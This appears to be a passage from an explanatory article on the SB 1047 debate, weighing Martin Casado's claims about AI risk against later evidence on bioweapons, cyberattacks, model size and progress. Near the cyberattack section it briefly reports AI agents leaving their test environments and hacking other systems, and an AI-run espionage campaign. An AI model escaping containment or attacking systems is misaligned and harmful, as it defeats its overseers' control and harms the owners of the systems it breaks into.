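Hendrycks was accused of having a financial interest in the bill. On 19 July Pirate Wires reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety and security tools, which had launched publicly three days earlier. The bill, which his centre co-sponsored, would have required outside audits, and Gray Swan looked well placed to supply the data for them.

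Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave away at about $20 million, though this was a paper value for a very young company.

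The apparent conflict of interest was worth reporting, because a law that makes companies prove their models are safe should raise demand for safety testing, regardless of what one supplier promises about its products. But Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company while the bill was still pending and kept supporting the bill, which is hard to reconcile with a financial motive. He had also warned publicly about extinction from AI more than a year before the company launched.

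Casado criticised the movement around Hendrycks when he spoke to Krishnan a month later, but did not repeat the accusation. None of these accounts quotes Hendrycks answering Casado directly, on his motives or on marginal risk.

The bill's supporters made the same kind of charge against a16z. The firm presented itself as the defender of "little tech", but Lovely pointed out that it had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. a16z itself said it had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. It had also backed a start-up founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who did not mention the investment in her Fortune article against the bill. Casado did not mention it either when he cited Li to Krishnan as a credible opponent.

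Casado said that nobody at the firm had told him to campaign and that this was "100% a personal issue". He may well have been sincere, since he had a long history with arguments over internet law. In December, though, he said that an investor should not drive the conversation, then told Brice, "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation."

### Expertise

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, endorsed SB 1047. When Krishnan raised their names, Casado called them "two Canadian academics who have no experience in tech policy at all". He said they could have opinions without suffering the consequences because they did not live in California.

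Casado was wrong about Bengio, who was then chairing an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government had commissioned, and who had testified to the US Senate in 2023. Casado also applied the residence test unevenly. He accepted LeCun, an opponent of the bill who lives outside California, because LeCun worked for a Californian company. Hinton had also worked for one, Google, for ten years until 2023.

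In a letter that Lovely quotes, they joined the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in arguing that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons. They wrote that such risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades", and were likely enough to justify safety tests. This was a forecast by well-informed people, not the demonstration of a new risk that Casado was asking for, and he could have said so. Knowing how neural networks learn also doesn't make somebody an authority on how liability affects start-ups. But Casado mostly disputed their standing to speak and didn't address their forecast.

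Casado told Krishnan that the opposition was vastly larger than the support and that every founder he had spoken to was against the bill, but founders who talk to a venture capitalist are not a random sample. Lovely reports that more than a hundred employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic later backed the bill. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

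Casado's own expertise came under attack over a claim from 2023. Researchers often call AI models black boxes, because they can see all the numbers inside a model and still not know why it gives a particular answer. In letters to President Biden and the British Parliament, a16z wrote that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Casado wrote in his own Senate statement of 6 December 2023 that the industry had "now solved this problem". The claim supported his argument that open models were safe because anybody could inspect them.

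The statement was plainly untrue. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, admitted that he had not proofread it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". Both replies appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

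The same page states that Casado, "when pressed", acknowledged that the claim was wrong. Lovely likewise wrote that Casado had retracted it but still had it pinned to the top of his X profile months later. These accounts trace back to a June 2024 post on X in which Lovely presented admissions by both Carmack and Casado. Neither later account quotes Casado's words, so it is unclear whether he thought he had been careless or had meant something narrower. Both come from his critics, though he and a16z did not respond when given the chance for an article Lovely co-wrote. According to If Anyone Builds It, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

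The episode matters more for SB 1047 than the quarrel over credentials does, because developers who could read a model's abilities from its parameters would have less need to test it before release. By mid-2024 Casado was no longer denying that models are opaque. He told Labenz that nobody had understood the internet either, which implies that people can live with the opacity.

### The veto and SB 53

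In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom objected that a law aimed at only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held the view about small models. Casado had argued something close to it in August. He told Krishnan that size and danger were unrelated, and that a small model built on sensitive data to design weapons would be far more dangerous than a big general one. He used this to argue against regulating models by size, and did not ask for rules on small ones. He would also have agreed with Newsom about looking at uses and evidence, but they disagreed about timing. Newsom wrote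 that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he endorsed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for careless companies.

These overlaps do not show that Casado persuaded Newsom. According to Lovely, a16z had hired one of Newsom's close advisers as a lobbyist. But Astral Codex Ten described the firm as one of several major players, and perhaps not the most influential. It suggested that Ron Conway, an investor and major donor to Newsom, had changed the governor's mind, but did not prove it.

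Some opponents liked parts of the bill. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticised it, told the Lawfare podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that idea, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
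| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
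| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

For a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 also dropped the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, along with the developer liability that duty created. Casado had told Brice that this liability made SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills. The revenue test in SB 53 addressed much of the complaint about start-ups. But the new law still regulates developers and uses a compute threshold, both of which Casado had opposed.

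SB 53 also kept a version of the marginal-risk test. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere, but no other general-purpose AI model qualifies as a source. SB 1047 had allowed comparison with smaller models.

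## Have Casado's factual claims about AI held up?

Casado's case against SB 1047 rested on factual claims about AI, most of which he made in two interviews in mid-2024 and an essay that December. The best evidence on biological weapons supports his claims about the models of that time. The evidence on hacking has become less favorable to him, although he can dismiss much of it because he counts a risk as marginal only if it is a new kind of risk. He was wrong that AI progress was slowing.

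### Biological weapons

Casado complained on The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2024 that people were worrying about "theoretical threats on bioweapons that don't even exist yet". In August he told Sriram Krishnan that nobody had demonstrated "new types of threats that you couldn't do with existing software systems".

Casado cited as a precedent CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that can make changes people pass on to their children. He said scientists had mostly policed themselves and CRISPR had turned out to be very useful. Nathan Labenz replied with the example of gene drives, which use CRISPR to copy an altered gene into both chromosomes in each generation until a whole population carries it. The two techniques are closely related but have very different consequences, and Labenz thought the dispute over AI was likewise about how powerful it would become. Casado agreed, but saw no sign that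 computer systems would ever behave like gene drives.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the kind of experiment Casado had been asking for. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly split 153 novices into two groups and had them do tasks in a real laboratory that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the AI models of the time. The other could use the internet but not the models, which is close to the baseline Casado and Krishnan had proposed.

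The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but even that fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times (more than a doubling).

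This is decent support for what Casado said in 2024. If the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at best, the weaker models he was discussing probably gave them no more.

It is much less useful as a guide to the models of late 2026. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

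Nobody in the trial used either model, since both came out more than a year after it ended. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less from the same assistant. Anthropic's decisions to treat models as dangerous do not measure how much better people do in a laboratory with them. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence than either the original trial or Anthropic's judgments.

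Casado's definition also makes the lower threshold look unimportant, since help with a known weapon is not a new class of risk. SB 1047 did not distinguish between new and known classes of risk. A model that let many more people make a known pathogen could be extremely dangerous.

### Cyberattacks

In his December 2024 essay, Casado recalled that many people had thought GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, was too dangerous to release. He wrote that models many times more powerful had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape".

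There were already some warning signs. Labenz had asked Casado about research in which GPT-4 found and exploited unknown flaws in software. Casado had seen the result but answered that human intuition fails with so much computing and data, and that people should map models to formal systems instead of trading anecdotes. When Labenz imagined malware that used a model to search a victim's computer, Casado said putting that kind of intelligence on the machine was "science fiction" at that point.

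It was a fair description in 2024, but it soon became outdated. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including sorting stolen data by its value to spies. This differed somewhat from what Labenz had described, because the model ran on Anthropic's servers and not on the victims' machines. But the model did analyse the stolen data, a job that Casado had said attackers could give to a group of people.

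Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that in April 2026 the company restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, or turning known mistakes in a program into working attacks. The jump came about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had brought a practical gain in *finding* flaws.

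By autumn the change had reached ordinary attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

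Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck that show a similar pattern. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

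If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows, the number exploited still rises. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to harm, because one exploited flaw may affect a handful of people or millions. A flaw that a defender finds first is good news if somebody fixes it, but often nobody has yet. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of those its AI had found, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

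Under Casado's definition, all of this adds very little marginal risk, since the British agency said the attacks were not novel. Kapoor and colleagues treat marginal risk as an amount, so they would count the extra attacks that got past people's defences.

The academics' definition fits this evidence better, since attacks have increased even though the methods are familiar. But the British findings partly support Casado, because they suggest that better security and prosecution would address most current attacks. A safety plan for the largest models would do little to stop criminals who use cheap open models.

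Casado's firm, a16z, now describes the threat in stronger terms than he did. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (2026), the firm wrote in a newsletter of 16 November that AI was making attacks faster and cheaper and bringing back the emergency conditions of earlier decades. Although these are the firm's words, not Casado's, they are awkward for him because he had used the early internet, with its security crises, as his example of a technology that passed the test for marginal risk.

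As late as January 2026, Casado saw no evidence that AI developers had built something nobody could contain. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Describing AI as having "minimal effects on the threat landscape" was defensible in 2024 but would be wrong now.

### Size and danger

Casado objected to regulating models by size because, as he told Krishnan, "There literally is no connection between size and risk." He even suspected that larger models were safer, because a general model averages its answers and a specialised one does not.

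Wiener had already defended the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations on narrower grounds. In his July 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he called it a clear way to *exclude* models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. Developers had tested the then publicly available models for highly hazardous abilities, he wrote, and none of those models had used that much computing. The threshold determined which models needed testing, so it could be justified even if some large models were not dangerous.

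The letter also contradicts something Casado said a month later. He told Krishnan that the industry, including "even small companies", had caught up with 10^26 within a year and a half of President Biden's executive order, which used the same number. The order was ten months old at the time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, passed that threshold, so Casado's timing was about right as a forecast. But xAI had one of the largest computing clusters in the world, so it was not a small company in the sense that mattered to the debate.

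Casado was right that small specialised models can be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring of a drug-design program so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and designing one is far from producing a weapon, but the program was much smaller than the models SB 1047 would have covered.

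Labenz gave Casado another example, Evo, a model trained on the DNA of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per unit of training data, gives about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The threshold is nearly 8,000 times higher. King and colleagues later used Evo and its successor to design complete viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses do not infect people, and the project needed expert biologists, but it shows that a specialised model can produce something new and alive.

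This is hard to reconcile with Casado's main argument, however. He told Krishnan there was "extreme evidence" that a small, focused model could create novel weapons, "for sure". If so, someone had already shown an AI risk that might be new in kind, and he should have wanted policy for it. In his December essay, he instead argued that AI was "tremendously safe", citing cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. But he had told Labenz that driving systems were "hugely specialized", so their safety record is poor evidence about general models like those SB 1047 covered.

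Among general models, size does matter, and "no connection" is much too strong. The strongest models come from companies that can pay for enormous training runs, and one of those companies produced the April jump in hacking ability. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Outsiders can't measure the relationship exactly because the leading developers do not publish how much computing they use. Better training methods also account for part of the gain. Still, a regulator looking in 2026 for general models that might be newly dangerous would sensibly start with the most expensive.

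That regulator would miss the cheap models that attackers are using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 that competed with leading American ones, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train by the same rule of thumb, a thirtieth of the threshold. Its developer put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below the bill's $100 million minimum, which the state agency could not have lowered. Wiener's bill would have covered new dangers when they first appeared in the largest models, but not after cheap models could pose them too.

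### Averaging and the pace of progress

Casado had a technical reason for thinking that large models were limited. He told Labenz that a language model does something close to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values near it, giving the closest ones the most weight. If two similar houses sold for $300,000 and $400,000, the estimate for a third will fall between those prices. By this reasoning, which he summarized as "distribution in, distribution out", a model trained on everything people have written would give roughly the response of an average person and become less reliable where examples are rare.

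Casado accepted that averaging can produce new combinations. He also cited Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, for the idea that a model uses a prompt as new evidence to update its predictions, as in Bayesian statistics. But he saw no sign that language models would be "good at new things" beyond this.

Part of the description is accurate. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each "attention" step does compute a weighted average:

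output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The v's, however, are the model's internal representations of the words in front of it, not the answers that people gave in the training data. After each averaging step, the model transforms the result in ways that are not averages, and it repeats the whole process many times, so a limit on one step is not a limit on the whole calculation. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work, including ones no person wrote down.

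A solution to the invariant subspace problem from 2 December 2026 is hard to reconcile with averaging, because the average of what people had written about the problem did not contain the answer. Mathematicians had worked for decades on the problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample and that the company posted the five-page proof under the name of its model Claude. Proof-checking software accepted a formal version.

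Casado does have a partial defence. He told Labenz that computers could far surpass people in areas governed by axioms, most clearly mathematics, because the rules narrow the search. He doubted that this would carry over to the physical world, where small errors grow and exceptions are common. Labenz answered that people don't simulate the universe either. He said they look at their surroundings and choose a good next action, and that an AI that did this better than a person would be powerful enough to worry about.

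Casado was more plainly mistaken about the pace of progress. In August 2024 he told Krishnan that models seemed to be "slowing down". He said that processor speeds, memory and network speeds had all looked as if they would rise forever, and all had levelled off. He had earlier given Labenz a more specific reason, that each equal improvement in a model required about ten times as much of the inputs. Labenz accepted that progress would probably level off one day, but asked why it should do so below human ability.

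The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, is a convenient check because Epoch AI measured its recent trend from September 2024, a month after Casado spoke to Krishnan. The best score rose by about 14 points a year over that period. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend.

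A second measure comes closer to his argument about rising costs. That month, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws, which Casado was relying on, would have suggested a slowdown. The figures cover one company's models on one kind of text, and a lower loss does not correspond exactly to more dangerous abilities, but the trend is the opposite of what he expected.

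He may still be right that progress will level off eventually. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential, and he didn't say when the slowdown would come. He also told Krishnan that computer systems tend to flatten and then "go up on new fixes", which is a reason to be careful about relying on any slowdown for safety.
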